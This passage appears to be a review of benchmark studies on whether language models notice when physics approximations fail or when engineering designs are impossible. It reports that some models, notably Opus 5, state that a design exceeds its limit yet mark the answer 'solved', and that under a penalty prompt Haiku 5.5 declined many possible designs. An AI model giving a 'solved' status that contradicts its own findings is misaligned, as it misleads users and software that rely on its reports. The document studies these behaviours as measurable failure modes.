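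Several of these corrections are specialist knowledge, and Ran and colleagues say that their test leans towards relatively uncommon formulas. Low scores on the raindrop or the ice crystal may mostly reflect how rarely the replacement formula appears in a model's training data. That explanation is less convincing for vapour pressure, since any introductory meteorology course covers its exponential growth.

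Ran and colleagues later reworded three of the seven (vapour pressure, the raindrop and the spectral line) for their training experiments, and left those three out when they calculated the range of 13 to 57 points. With the new wording, Qwen3.5-9B solved every spectral-line problem at least once in 64 attempts, but still solved none of the vapour-pressure problems and only 5% of the raindrop ones. The spectral-line failure may therefore be partly due to the original wording, while the other two failures seem to depend less on it.

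### What thinking changes

Thinking did not consistently reduce the loss among the open models. It cut the loss by more than half for Gemma 4 31B but added 22 points to it for Qwen3-8B. The loss grew by about 2 points for Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.2 8B, too little to mean much given the intervals.

The gap between a model's in-regime and out-of-regime scores can grow even when both improve. On 38 traps and the textbook problems they were based on, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's score from 9% to 29% on the traps and from 27% to 54% on the originals, which widened the gap from 18 to 25 points.

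Ran, Ma and colleagues count only traps whose original problem the same model has solved. This method is worth copying, because if a model cannot solve the original problem, its failure on the trap doesn't show whether it noticed the change. On their set of 67 traps, thinking reduced the failure rate for all four models they tested with and without it: from 36% to 29% for Qwen3.5-9B, from 21% to 11% for Qwen3.6-27B, from 21% to 6% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 7% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the traps involve a sign or a definition rather than a change of regime.

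One of the 67 traps shows how hard such a change can be to spot. Two balls, each 4 cm across, sit with their centres 8 cm apart on a frictionless surface at 43° north. Someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speeds, and the Earth's rotation bends each ball's path to its right. The task is to find the highest speed at which they miss each other. The usual method treats the sideways drift as small and checks only whether the balls clear each other at the midpoint, which gives 3.98 millionths of a metre per second. At that speed, however, the balls touch before reaching the midpoint. Their paths are arcs of circles, and the correct speed is 2.98 millionths. Seven of the nine configurations gave the midpoint answer at least once, in 18 of 27 runs altogether.

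Frontier models with thinking on do far better on traps. Ran and colleagues ran several models on 46 regime traps and on the original problems, with these results:

| Model | Thinking | Correct on 46 traps | Correct on the original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | off | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | on | 98.6% | 92.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | off | 56.5% | 69.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | on | 97.1% | 91.3% |
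| GPT-5.4 | off | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | off | 14.5% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | off | 67.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | on | 73.9% | 79.7% |

With thinking on, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.5 almost always avoided these traps, scoring 97% and 99%. This is strong evidence that at least some language models can adapt to a change of regime. Most people who use a frontier model for a serious calculation will have thinking on, so these scores are more relevant to them than the losses of 12 to 32 points.

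The scores cover only those two models, though, and Ran and colleagues did not test either one on the 72 mechanisms with thinking on. We therefore can't tell from this study whether GPT-5.5's 12-point loss there would also disappear. With thinking off, GPT-5.5 scored almost as well on the traps as on the originals, and turning thinking on raised both scores.

The traps may also favour strong models. To make sure that the questions were fair, Ran, Ma and colleagues kept a trap in their set of 67 only if a frontier model could solve it. GPT-5.5 had proposed 62 of the 67. They warn that this selection in itself favours the top scores. The 46 traps belong to a later and larger collection based on the same textbook problems. If they were filtered in the same way, part of the 97 to 99% comes from that selection. This would also help to explain the odd result that both models did better on the traps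 than on the unaltered problems.

### A control for the change itself

A model might do worse on an altered problem for reasons unrelated to the regime. For example, it may have partly memorized the textbook version, so that any alteration makes errors more likely. To check this, Ran and colleagues compared regime traps with problems in which they changed a geometrical detail but left the usual method valid.

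The criteria for an established deficit were written down before the experiment. A configuration had to lose at least 20 points on the mechanisms, and its accuracy had to drop at least 15 points more on the regime traps than on the geometry problems, with both intervals excluding zero. Fifteen of the 16 configurations met the first criterion. Only Qwen3-8B with thinking on met both, and its accuracy dropped 25 points more (interval 7 to 43) on the regime traps than on the geometry problems.

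That is a weak result for the second part, but it is not evidence that the other models have no deficit. The comparison used only 38 regime traps, and most of the intervals were more than 30 points wide. Averaged over all configurations, the difference was 11.1 points (−0.4 to 22.8). A set of 54 new traps gave a difference of 12.7 points (4.4 to 21.3), which met the preset criterion for a replication.

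These models seem to lose extra points on textbook problems that cross a limit, probably around 12 on average. Almost all of the losses on the 72 mechanisms were larger. The uncommon replacement formulas may account for much of the difference, so a tester should not expect a loss of 40 or 50 points on everyday questions.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published results from the four-version test for models later than GPT-5.5, so the closest evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of tests. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists correct the faulty questions and answer keys in six physics benchmarks. GPT-5.6-Sol then scored between 79% and 95% on them. It still got some questions wrong by applying a valid result outside its scope, but we can't tell how common this error is without matched problems where the result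 does hold. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) does use matched pairs, and it tests Sonnet 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its problems concern structures and machine parts.

Ran and colleagues have published their templates and code, so anyone with access to a newer model can run the test on it. The most useful addition would be to test a frontier model, with thinking enabled, on all four versions of the 72 mechanisms. Filling the templates with new numbers would guard against a model reusing published answers, but the model could still have learned the mechanisms themselves.

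## Physics: altered textbook problems and faulty benchmarks

When a model's answer to a physics problem is marked wrong, the model, the problem or the marking may be at fault. Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which is most common. Ran, Ma and colleagues built traps to go with AtmosCoder-Bench, and the results suggest that models often keep using an approximation after it no longer holds. Physicists who reviewed six other benchmarks for Ansari and colleagues blamed the model for only 19 of the 308 errors they examined.

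### Six kinds of trap

Strong models now solve almost all the ordinary problems in AtmosCoder-Bench. With thinking on, GPT-5.5 scored 97.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.0%, while the weakest of the 16 configurations, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 41.1%. Changing the numbers or wording did not reliably change any configuration's score, so the models were probably not just recalling printed answers.

Changing a condition had more effect. Nine configurations attempted each of the 67 traps three times, and the share they solved depended on the kind of change:

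| Kind of trap | Example of the change | Attempts solved |
|---|---|---|
| Regime | Two balls start so close together that a small-drift approximation fails | 42% |
| Geometry | A geometrical detail now affects the answer | 63% |
| Sign or direction | An "east wind", which blows from the east, becomes an "eastward wind" | 78% |
| Choice of formula | A low-pressure centre becomes a high-pressure one | 82% |
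| Definition | The question asks for the air's absolute speed instead of its speed over the ground | 86% |
| Averaging | The heat flux is an average over a layer instead of the value at the surface | 87% |

The 42% for regime traps is based on at most ten problems. Ran, Ma and colleagues don't report the size of each group, but the nine configurations succeeded in about 80% of all trap attempts, and the rates in the table can average to that only if the regime-trap group is this small.

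The 42% also mixes strong and weak configurations. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with thinking on, failed only 8 and 7 of their 201 attempts across all kinds of trap. On traps whose original problem the model had solved, both failed 3%, compared with 36% for the weakest configuration. These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that "even frontier models remain weak" on such problems, although the way the traps were selected favours the strongest models.

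Some traps outside the regime group also involve a failed approximation. One gives the winds at 80° north and asks, among other things, for the vorticity, a measure of how fast the air rotates. The usual formula treats the Earth's surface as flat and omits a term that applies on a sphere, U tan φ/R, where U is the eastward wind, φ the latitude and R the Earth's radius. In this problem the flat formula gives 10 units and the omitted term is 17.8. With the same wind at 10° north, the term would be about 0.6. Ran, Ma and colleagues classify this trap as one about choosing a formula. Of 27 attempts, 6 solved it and 12 gave exactly the flat-surface answers. In one of those 12, DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote that the latitude and radius were "not needed".

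### The two-ball trap, step by step

In the trap problem with two balls, each ball has diameter d = 4 cm, and their centres start S = 8 cm apart. The Earth's rotation gives a ball moving at speed v a sideways acceleration fv, where f is about 0.0001 per second at 43° north.

The usual method assumes that the balls meet at the midpoint and that the sideways push keeps the same direction throughout. Each ball then takes a time S/2v to get there and drifts sideways by

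$$\tfrac{1}{2}fv\left(\frac{S}{2v}\right)^2=\frac{fS^2}{8v}$$

The balls drift in opposite directions, so their centres are fS²/4v apart as they pass. They just miss if that distance equals d, which gives

$$v_{\text{usual}}=\frac{fS^2}{4d}=3.98\times10^{-6}\ \text{m/s}$$

In fact the push is always at right angles to the motion, so each ball follows a circle. The smallest distance between the centres is then

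$$r_{\min}=\sqrt{S^2+\left(\frac{2v}{f}\right)^2}-\frac{2v}{f}$$

and setting this equal to d gives

$$v_{\text{exact}}=\frac{f(S^2-d^2)}{4d}=2.98\times10^{-6}\ \text{m/s}$$

At the usual method's speed, r_min is only 3.3 cm, so the 4 cm balls collide.

The two answers differ by the factor 1 − (d/S)², so the size of the error depends on d/S. With the centres 4 metres apart, the usual answer would be only 0.01% too high. It would stay within the 5% marking tolerance down to a separation of about 18 cm, but at 8 cm it is 33% too high. The question gives both lengths but doesn't hint that their ratio matters, and only 5 of the 27 attempts produced the right speed. The configurations that gave the usual answer here had solved the original problem.

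### How multiple choice inflates scores

Multiple-choice questions can hide this kind of error. Suppose a version of the 90° pendulum question offers 2.37, 3.1, 4.4 and 5.2 seconds. A model that uses the standard formula gets 2.01 seconds, which isn't listed, so it picks the nearest option, 2.37. It gets full marks without accounting for the large angle.

Ran, Ma and colleagues measured the effect on 670 questions from AtmosSci-Bench, an earlier multiple-choice test by another group. They ran the same questions with the four options shown and with the options hidden. When the options were hidden, the model had to compute the answer in code. In some responses the model did what the pendulum example describes, and in the clearest cases it wrote that its value was not among the options and then chose one.

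To make the comparison fair, they discounted lucky guesses. With four options, a score p becomes (p − ¼)/(1 − ¼), so that pure guessing scores zero. They also accepted computed answers within 20% of the key instead of the usual 5%, and removed questions with defective keys:

| Model | Options shown | Options hidden | Difference after discounting guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, thinking on | 96.5% | 79.8% | 15.5 points |
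| GPT-5.5, thinking off | 85.8% | 69.0% | 12.1 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking off | 90.0% | 60.0% | 26.7 points |

Defects affected 19 of the 67 templates from which AtmosSci-Bench generates its questions. With the defective questions included, six models scored 20 to 39 points lower on computed answers than on multiple choice. Removing those questions raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, so errors in the answer key explain part of the apparent weakness in calculation.

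### Six benchmarks, checked by physicists

Ansari and colleagues looked for such faults in benchmarks that researchers commonly use to rank frontier models. Their reviewers assigned each error to one of three causes. In a benchmark error, the question or its official answer is defective. In a grader error, the model was right but the marking program rejected its answer. Only the remaining cases count as model errors.

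After the reviewers had corrected or removed the faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score over four attempts rose on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
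| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

(The original CritPt score is an average over five attempts, reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.)

Some of the marking faults were elementary. PHYBench's grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed the equivalent √6P/18. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 CritPt questions under review before their wording was changed, so most of the rise in CritPt scores comes from changes to the marking and answer keys.

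The corrected scores are probably a little too high, though. For the first four benchmarks in the table, reviewers saw only questions where the model's answers had originally been marked wrong, so a faulty question stayed in if the model's answer matched its key. On HLE-Physics, the reviewers removed 86 questions, all from those marked wrong. If the model had scored zero on those 86, removing them would alone raise its score from 47.3% to about 82%. CMT-Benchmark gives a cleaner comparison because experts reviewed all 50 questions, repaired 29 and removed one, and the same grader was used before and after.

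On the first four benchmarks, two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected questions and disagreed in 22 cases about whether the model was at fault. A third review settled each dispute, and the final count was 12 model errors out of 250. Counting all 22 disputed cases as model errors would raise the total to at most 34, so the main finding doesn't depend on how the disputes were settled.

In one UGPhysics question, the answer key applied a rule outside its range. The question asks whether a particle on a spring can ever return to its resting position faster with less than critical damping. The key's answer is no, presumably based on the familiar rule that critical damping is fastest. That rule is about settling without overshoot, which the question doesn't mention. A critically damped particle released from rest only approaches the resting position, while a less damped one passes through it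 in a finite time. GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes, and the benchmark marked it wrong.

Another question asks for the force between the ends of a thermally isolated polymer chain when they are a small distance x apart. The answer key gives a force proportional to x. GPT-5.6-Sol's formula multiplies the key's expression by exp(3x²/2n²ℓ²), where nℓ is the length of the fully stretched chain. The extra factor changes the force by only 1.5% when x is a tenth of that length, and the model also gave the simpler formula for small x. The grader still rejected the answer. A marking program that doesn't check whether two formulas agree within the stated regime will penalise models for giving a more general result.

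### The errors that remained

On 45 of the corrected questions, GPT-5.6-Sol still got at most one of its four attempts right. Ansari and colleagues describe three common patterns, two of which concern the range in which a result holds.

Some answers applied a correct result where its conditions fail. One question is about a projectile that explodes in flight. Without air resistance, the centre of mass of the fragments continues along the original path while all of them are in the air, and textbooks use this to relate the fragments' landing points. But the fragments may land at different times, and the argument fails once the ground pushes on the first one to land. All four attempts at the question used the argument anyway.

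Other answers were correct for only part of the range the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question includes the case where electrons cannot hop between sites, so the material cannot be a superconductor. All four attempts overlooked this case and concluded that the material was superconducting. The third pattern, answering a slightly different question from the one asked, isn't specific to approximations. The paper doesn't report how many of the 45 questions fit each pattern.

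### Whether the two studies conflict

In both studies, the best models score near the top of the scale on ordinary, well-posed problems, but smaller models do not. On the corrected CMT-Benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B scored 54.6%, about 33 points below GPT-5.6-Sol.

The apparent conflict is about whether models notice that an approximation fails, which the corrected benchmarks test less than the traps do. When a question lacked an assumption, the CMT-Benchmark and CritPt reviewers often added it. One question listed statements about a model magnet, including that it has a certain phase transition. That statement is true only if a quantity called g is zero, so the repaired version begins with "At g = 0". This makes the question fair, but models no longer need to notice that the statement depends on g. In a trap, the model is given the facts that invalidate the usual method but must recognize for itself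 what they imply.

A model with a near-perfect score on corrected benchmarks may therefore still make mistakes when a question doesn't state the relevant limit. Results on the AtmosCoder-Bench traps suggest that the strongest models, with thinking on, rarely make these mistakes in textbook problems.

Familiar formulas also appear to influence frontier models outside textbook problems. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of invented worlds with different physical laws. The models had to infer the laws from observations and then make predictions. In the hardest world, they almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often calculated its size with a relation from ordinary physics, and none of the 15 runs passed. The study is small, its pass mark is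 demanding, and inferring unfamiliar laws is harder than checking an angle. Still, the models' wrong ratios look much like errors from using a standard formula.

### Tests that ask for an approximation

A few benchmarks ask the model to construct an approximation instead of testing whether it notices that one has failed. Roggeveen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HARDMath2*, collected 211 problems that students wrote or adapted for a graduate course in applied mathematics at Harvard. One of them is

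$$\varepsilon y''-xy'+x^3y=0,\qquad y(0)=A,\quad y(1)=B,\qquad \varepsilon\ll1$$

The solver first has to decide which terms matter where, a technique known as dominant balance. Over most of the range the first term is negligible, and dropping it leaves an equation with the solution Ae^(x³/3). As with the damped weight released from rest, the simpler equation has room for only one of the two conditions. The solution fits y(0) = A but generally misses y(1) = B. Near x = 1, y must change rapidly to reach B, so the first term matters again in a thin region called a boundary layer. Adding a correction for that region gives

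$$y\approx Ae^{x^3/3}+\left(B-Ae^{1/3}\right)e^{-(1-x)/\varepsilon}$$

With A = 1, B = 2 and ε = 0.01, the correction is 0.60 at x = 1 and less than 0.0001 at x = 0.9.

Other problems need the WKB method (named after Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin), which handles solutions that vary very rapidly by writing them as an exponential with a small ε in the denominator of the exponent. The scores from 2025 were:

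| Model | All problems | Boundary layers | WKB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 60.1% | 77.8% | 61.5% |
| o3 | 52.5% | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.9% | 22.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.4% | 1.4% | 14.3% |

These models are now several generations old, so the table is weak evidence of how current ones perform. The scores are also low partly because students had to write a problem each week that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not solve.

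The marking raises the same difficulty as the polymer question. In the boundary-layer solution, replacing (1 − x)/ε with (1 − x²)/2ε gives another approximation that is just as good to leading order. With the values above, the two differ by less than 0.002 everywhere. Roggeveen and colleagues compare a model's formula with the answer key by giving every variable a random value between one and two. If ε is one of those variables, its value is far outside the regime ε ≪ 1, and two equally valid approximations need not agree at such values.

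Earlier physics benchmarks also reported that models misapplied physical ideas, though their evidence is weaker. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) set problems from advanced undergraduate to research level to test whether AI could become a reliable assistant for theoretical calculations. In *CMPhysBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models 520 questions about condensed matter physics. The best model, Grok 4, got under 30% right. The researchers attributed 66.5% of GPT-4o's errors and 56.3% of DeepSeek V3's to "Concept and Model Misuse". "Approximation Misuse" was a separate category and not one of the two largest.

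GPT-4o assigned these labels, and its judgements of whether answers were right correlated at only 0.56 with those of human experts. Ansari and colleagues also did not review CMPhysBench, so some of the "errors" may be faults in the benchmark's own questions or answers. The percentages are therefore early evidence of a problem rather than a reliable measure of its size.

### Checking a physics benchmark

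Anyone who wants to use a benchmark score as evidence about approximations should ask a few questions first:

- Did the question state the limit or supply the formula? When Ran, Ma and colleagues stripped formulas and constants from 169 textbook questions, Qwen3.5-9B lost 18.5 points and GPT-5.5 only 1.8. Questions that supply such help flatter small models most.
- Was thinking on? In the HARDMath2 results, models that reason at length scored 45% to 60% and the others 4% to 19%.
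- Who checked the key? Agreement between models is poor evidence, because they tend to make the same standard-formula errors. In one AtmosCoder-Bench problem about gravity and the Earth's rotation, 27 of 48 attempts gave exactly half the right answer by treating the Earth as a rigid sphere. A majority vote would have made that the key.
- How far is the wrong answer from the tolerance? In another AtmosCoder-Bench problem, 21 of 48 attempts dropped a small term and came out 5.5% low, just outside the 5% allowed. The authors count this among the clear failures, although they set aside a different problem because a 6.5% miss was too close to call.
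- Is there a control that changes the problem but leaves the method valid? Ran and colleagues included one in their later work. Students on the Harvard course found another kind, a complicated extra term that equals zero for the correct solution. Models that could often solve the original equation abandoned the right answer when they saw the new term. A test made up only of traps would miss this error, and would reward a model that distrusts every familiar method.

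## Engineering: designs beyond what a structure can bear

In structural engineering, a formula used outside its range can give an answer where no correct one exists. A steel beam cannot hold a load beyond its collapse load, so it has no bending moment at that load, but the usual equations still give one. This differs from a pendulum on a wide swing, where the standard formula gives the wrong period but a correct period exists. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether 12 language models notice when a design is beyond what the structure can bear. They used beams and spinning disks, and set each design a known percentage above or below its limit.

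### Why there is no right answer past the limit

A steel beam bends elastically at first, with the bending moment in proportion to the load. When the moment at some point reaches the plastic moment, M_p, the steel there yields right through and turns like a stiff hinge, which still carries M_p but no more. A beam with more supports than it needs doesn't collapse at its first hinge, because other parts take up the extra load. It collapses once it has enough hinges to fold.

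In one of the test problems, a span of L = 4.5 m carries a load P at a distance a = 1.8 m from one end and b = 2.7 m from the other, and M_p is 213.4 kN·m. The span folds when hinges form at both ends and under the load. On a span with freely turning ends, the load would cause a moment of Pab/L beneath it, and the two end hinges reduce that by M_p. The largest possible load therefore satisfies Pab/L − M_p = M_p, or

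$$P_{\max}=\frac{2M_pL}{ab}=395\ \text{kN}$$

The beam collapses at 1.162 times the reference load of 340 kN. In the problem, the load is 1.511 times the reference, or 514 kN. The steel under the load would then have to carry a bending moment of 341 kN·m, 60% more than it can.

Each beam problem has four answers to find, and only the residual moment depends on the stated load. This is the bending moment left at the middle support after the load has been raised to the stated level and removed. To find it, an engineer takes the moment at full load and subtracts the elastic effect of unloading, which is the load factor times a fixed number. The subtraction still gives a number when the load factor exceeds 1.162, so a model can report a residual moment for a beam that could never have held the load. No replacement formula would give a better answer, so the right response is to decline.

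The other problems concern turbine disks, which manufacturers spin above their operating speed before putting them into service. A disk bursts when the steel has yielded all the way from the central hole, of radius r, to the rim, of radius R. At that speed,

$$Y(R-r)=\frac{\rho\,\omega^2(R^3-r^3)}{3}+R\sigma$$

where Y is the yield stress, ρ the density, ω the angular speed and σ the outward pull of the blades on the rim, which also grows with ω². The left side is the disk's greatest resistance, and the right side is the pull of its own mass and its blades. For one steel disk the limit is 20,881 revolutions per minute, and the problem asks about the stresses after a test at 21,090.

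### What the 12 models did

The main test has 20 impossible and 20 possible beams, and 18 disks of each kind. The beams are 0.3% to 30% from collapse, and the disks are 0.3% to 6% from bursting. The model isn't told that some designs are impossible, but it can finish with the status "cannot solve" instead of "solved". Yang and Wang count that status, or a missing answer to one of the questions, as a rejection, and they count the rejection of a possible design as a false alarm.

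In separate calls, each model also answered ten questions that asked only for the limit and gave no load or speed to judge. The study used 4,860 calls, including those for the follow-up experiments.

The new problems also correct a weakness in an earlier test, described in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026). In that test, the size of a single stated number almost always distinguished an impossible problem from a possible one of the same type, so a solver could in principle have spotted the impossible ones without any mechanics. In the new set, using that number to tell them apart works little better than chance.

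| Model | Impossible beams rejected (of 20) | Impossible disks rejected (of 18) | False alarms (of 38) | Limits calculated correctly (of 10) | Calls without an answer (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 20 | 18 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 19 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
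| Haiku 5.5 | 7 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 19 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3 | 18 | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 17 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each rejected all 70 impossible designs across this test and a finer one, which included designs as little as 0.01% past the limit. Neither raised a false alarm on the 70 possible designs. For one beam, Opus 5.5 calculated that collapse occurs at 1.68934 times the reference load, compared this with the stated 1.68951, and rejected the design.

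Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beams but rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible ones. When asked for a beam's limit in a separate call, it was typically off by about 0.013%, so poor arithmetic can't explain why it accepted 11 beams that were between 3% and 30% past collapse. The separate calls don't show what Opus 5 calculated while it was answering the full problems, though.

GPT-6-Luna's 19 rejected beams look excellent until one sees that it also rejected 15 of the 20 possible ones.

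Fable 5.1 behaved as if it allowed a small tolerance. In an extra set of beams, it accepted all six that were 0.03% past the limit and rejected all six that were 0.1% past it. An engineer might reasonably ignore an overload of 0.03%, and the problems gave no precision for the data. A tolerance this small doesn't explain why Fable 5.1 also accepted five beams in the main test that were at least 0.3% past collapse.

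Yang and Wang chose beam and disk problems because they expected the beam's limit to be easier to calculate precisely than the disk's. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed more of the beam problems, whereas they should have missed more of the disk ones if calculation were the difficulty.

### Replies that report a violation and still say "solved"

One beam in the main test collapses at 1.701 times its reference load, and the problem raises the load to 2.211 times, 30% above the collapse load. Opus 5 wrote that the stated load exceeds the collapse load, but then gave the residual moment for a beam loaded only to the point of collapse and marked the whole problem "solved".

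An engineer who reads the full reply will see the warning, but software that reads only the status will pass the residual moment on as a valid result. A test should therefore record the written warning and the status separately.

In the main test, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 74 impossible designs between them. Yang and Wang sorted the replies with a program that searches the text for the limit and for statements that the design exceeds it:

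- In 27 replies, all from the two Opus models, the model stated the violation or at least wrote down a limit lower than the stated load or speed.
- In 29, the numbers fit a different structure from the one described, usually a beam with a stronger section at the middle support.
- In 18, there was no sign that the model had compared the design with its limit.

No person checked this sorting. Another language model read a sample of 94 accepted replies from across the study without seeing the program's labels, and agreed with those labels on 83 of them.

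The earlier study found the same pattern with other kinds of flaw. It used 30 problems, each in a possible and an impossible version. Yang and Wang report that Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved".

Eight of the 11 cases were about a beam resting on ground that can push up but not pull down. In one, the loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but the question gives a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction, set the reading aside and solved the rest. A human colleague might do the same and expect a reply. In five of the 11 cases, though, the correction appeared only in the prose, so a program reading the structured part of the answer would have missed it.

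### Asking only whether the design is possible

Yang and Wang next tested whether Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash could recognise an impossible design when asked to do only that. They wrote 40 new beam problems and 40 new disk problems, half of them impossible, and stated that all the data were exact. In one version of each problem, they asked for the full set of answers. In another, they asked only for a yes or no on whether the structure could reach the stated load or speed without collapsing or bursting.

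On the yes-or-no question, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was given only the beams, rejected all 20 of its impossible designs. Neither model rejected a possible design. But when asked for full answers with a single status, Opus 5 accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted 6 of its 20 and gave no answer for another 6.

The contrast was greatest near the collapse limit. Ten of the impossible beams exceeded that limit by at most 0.1%. Opus 5 rejected all ten when asked only whether the beam was feasible, but none when it gave full answers.

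GPT-6-Luna, which received only the disks, improved in a different way. In full answers it rejected 10 to 13 of the 20 possible disks, depending on the version. On the yes-or-no question it rejected none of the possible disks and 14 of the 20 impossible ones.

The yes-or-no question shortens the task and also mentions collapse or bursting, which gives the model a specific failure to check for. These results show that the models could make the comparison when asked, but not that they had made it while writing a full answer. They also suggest a quick safeguard, which is to ask the short question first and request the full calculation only if the answer is yes. This is similar to prompting a model to judge a formula before using it. Opus 5 answered the 80 yes-or-no questions in about 45 minutes, while one set of 80 full answers took more than nine hours. Nobody has yet tested this safeguard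 as a whole, and it works only if the designer knows which limit to ask about.

Giving the models the limit also worked. In another version, a reference sheet listed the collapse load or burst speed and whether the design was above or below it. Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6-Luna together then rejected 79 of 80 impossible designs with a single status. But they may have just followed the word "above", so this is weak evidence of how well they understand mechanics.

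### Wording, format, penalties and code

Three of the four answers about an impossible beam are still valid, but a single status covers all four, so a model that declines to give the residual moment must also withhold the other three. The original instructions also reserved "cannot solve" for cases where the model "cannot give a valid answer", which a model might read as permission to report what it can.

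Yang and Wang therefore gave Opus 5 the 40 beams from the main test in three formats, all run during the same hours. With the original wording, it rejected 3 of the 20 impossible beams. When the instructions said to decline "if any requested quantity has no valid value", it rejected 10. When each answer had a separate status, it rejected 14, and in all 14 it declined only the residual moment and got the other three answers right. None of the formats caused a false alarm.

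The separate status did not help consistently on new designs. It again added four rejections for Opus 5 on beams, but it reduced rejections on disks and made no difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash on beams.

The dilemma was also a poor explanation. If Opus 5 accepted impossible beams to avoid losing three good answers, it should have rejected more of them when asked only for the residual moment. But in a test with 20 impossible beams, all 10% or 30% past collapse, it rejected 14 when asked only for that moment and 18 when asked for all four answers.

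Changing the status label had a large effect in the earlier study, where Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name the defect. Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems instead of 12, and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 instead of 9. But some models solved fewer of the possible versions with the new label. Opus 4.8 solved 19 instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29. Anyone who changes a format to get more warnings should therefore rerun the possible problems too.

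Another prompt told the model that it would earn 1 point for a correct answer, lose 9 for a wrong one and get 0 for declining. Under this scoring, answering gains points on average only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. With this prompt, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible disks, up from 9 and 5 respectively, without a false alarm. On impossible beams, they improved only to 7 and 6 out of 20. Haiku 5.5 became so cautious that it rejected 16 of the 20 possible beams. The scoring gives no points for recognising that a design is impossible, so it can encourage a model to decline whenever it is unsure of its arithmetic.

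Letting Opus 5 run Python code did not help. It rejected 10 of the 18 impossible disks but none of the impossible beams. For 22 of the 28 designs it accepted, its own code had printed a limit below the stated load or speed.

### How much the test itself could explain

The most serious objection to the beam results is that the problem text leaves out a rule for the middle support, where two steel sections of different strength meet. Standard theory requires the hinge there to form in the weaker section, but the text states only that the section changes. If a solver used the stronger section, 14 of the 20 impossible beams would count as possible.

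This ambiguity explains only some of the misses. Six beams are impossible whichever section the solver uses, and Opus 5 rejected only one of them. For the other five, it wrote that the load was too high but still reported "solved". Opus 5 also seemed able to apply the rule. Among the possible beams it solved, the choice of section matters for 19, and its answers fit the weaker section for all of them. But its answers fit the stronger section for 11 of the 19 impossible beams that it accepted. When Yang and Wang added to the text the rule and a statement that the data were exact, Opus 5 rejected 5 of 20 beams, compared with none for the original text in the same session.

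Rounding matters for the smaller violations. An engineer who reads "span 7.7 m" may assume that the true length is between 7.65 and 7.75 m. If every input can vary in this way, each main-test beam up to 3% past collapse can become possible. The beams 10% and 30% past collapse stayed impossible in every combination of extreme values that Yang and Wang tried, so misses on those beams are better evidence.

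Some of the lowest scores also reflect calls without an answer, which Yang and Wang count as failures to reject. Gemini 4 Argon rejected 3 of 20 impossible beams, but it accepted only two of the other 17 and gave no answer for 15. Ten of those 15 calls reached the 45-minute time limit and five ended in software errors. This score is therefore poor evidence that the model accepts impossible designs, though a user would still have received no warning.

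Scores also changed between runs. With the same wording, Opus 5 rejected 1, 2, 3 and 0 of the 20 impossible beams on different days, a fairly consistent result. In the earlier study, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 impossible problems in three runs but only 12 in a fourth. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much, so a single run is not enough to compare two versions of a model.

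### A column checked by Euler's formula

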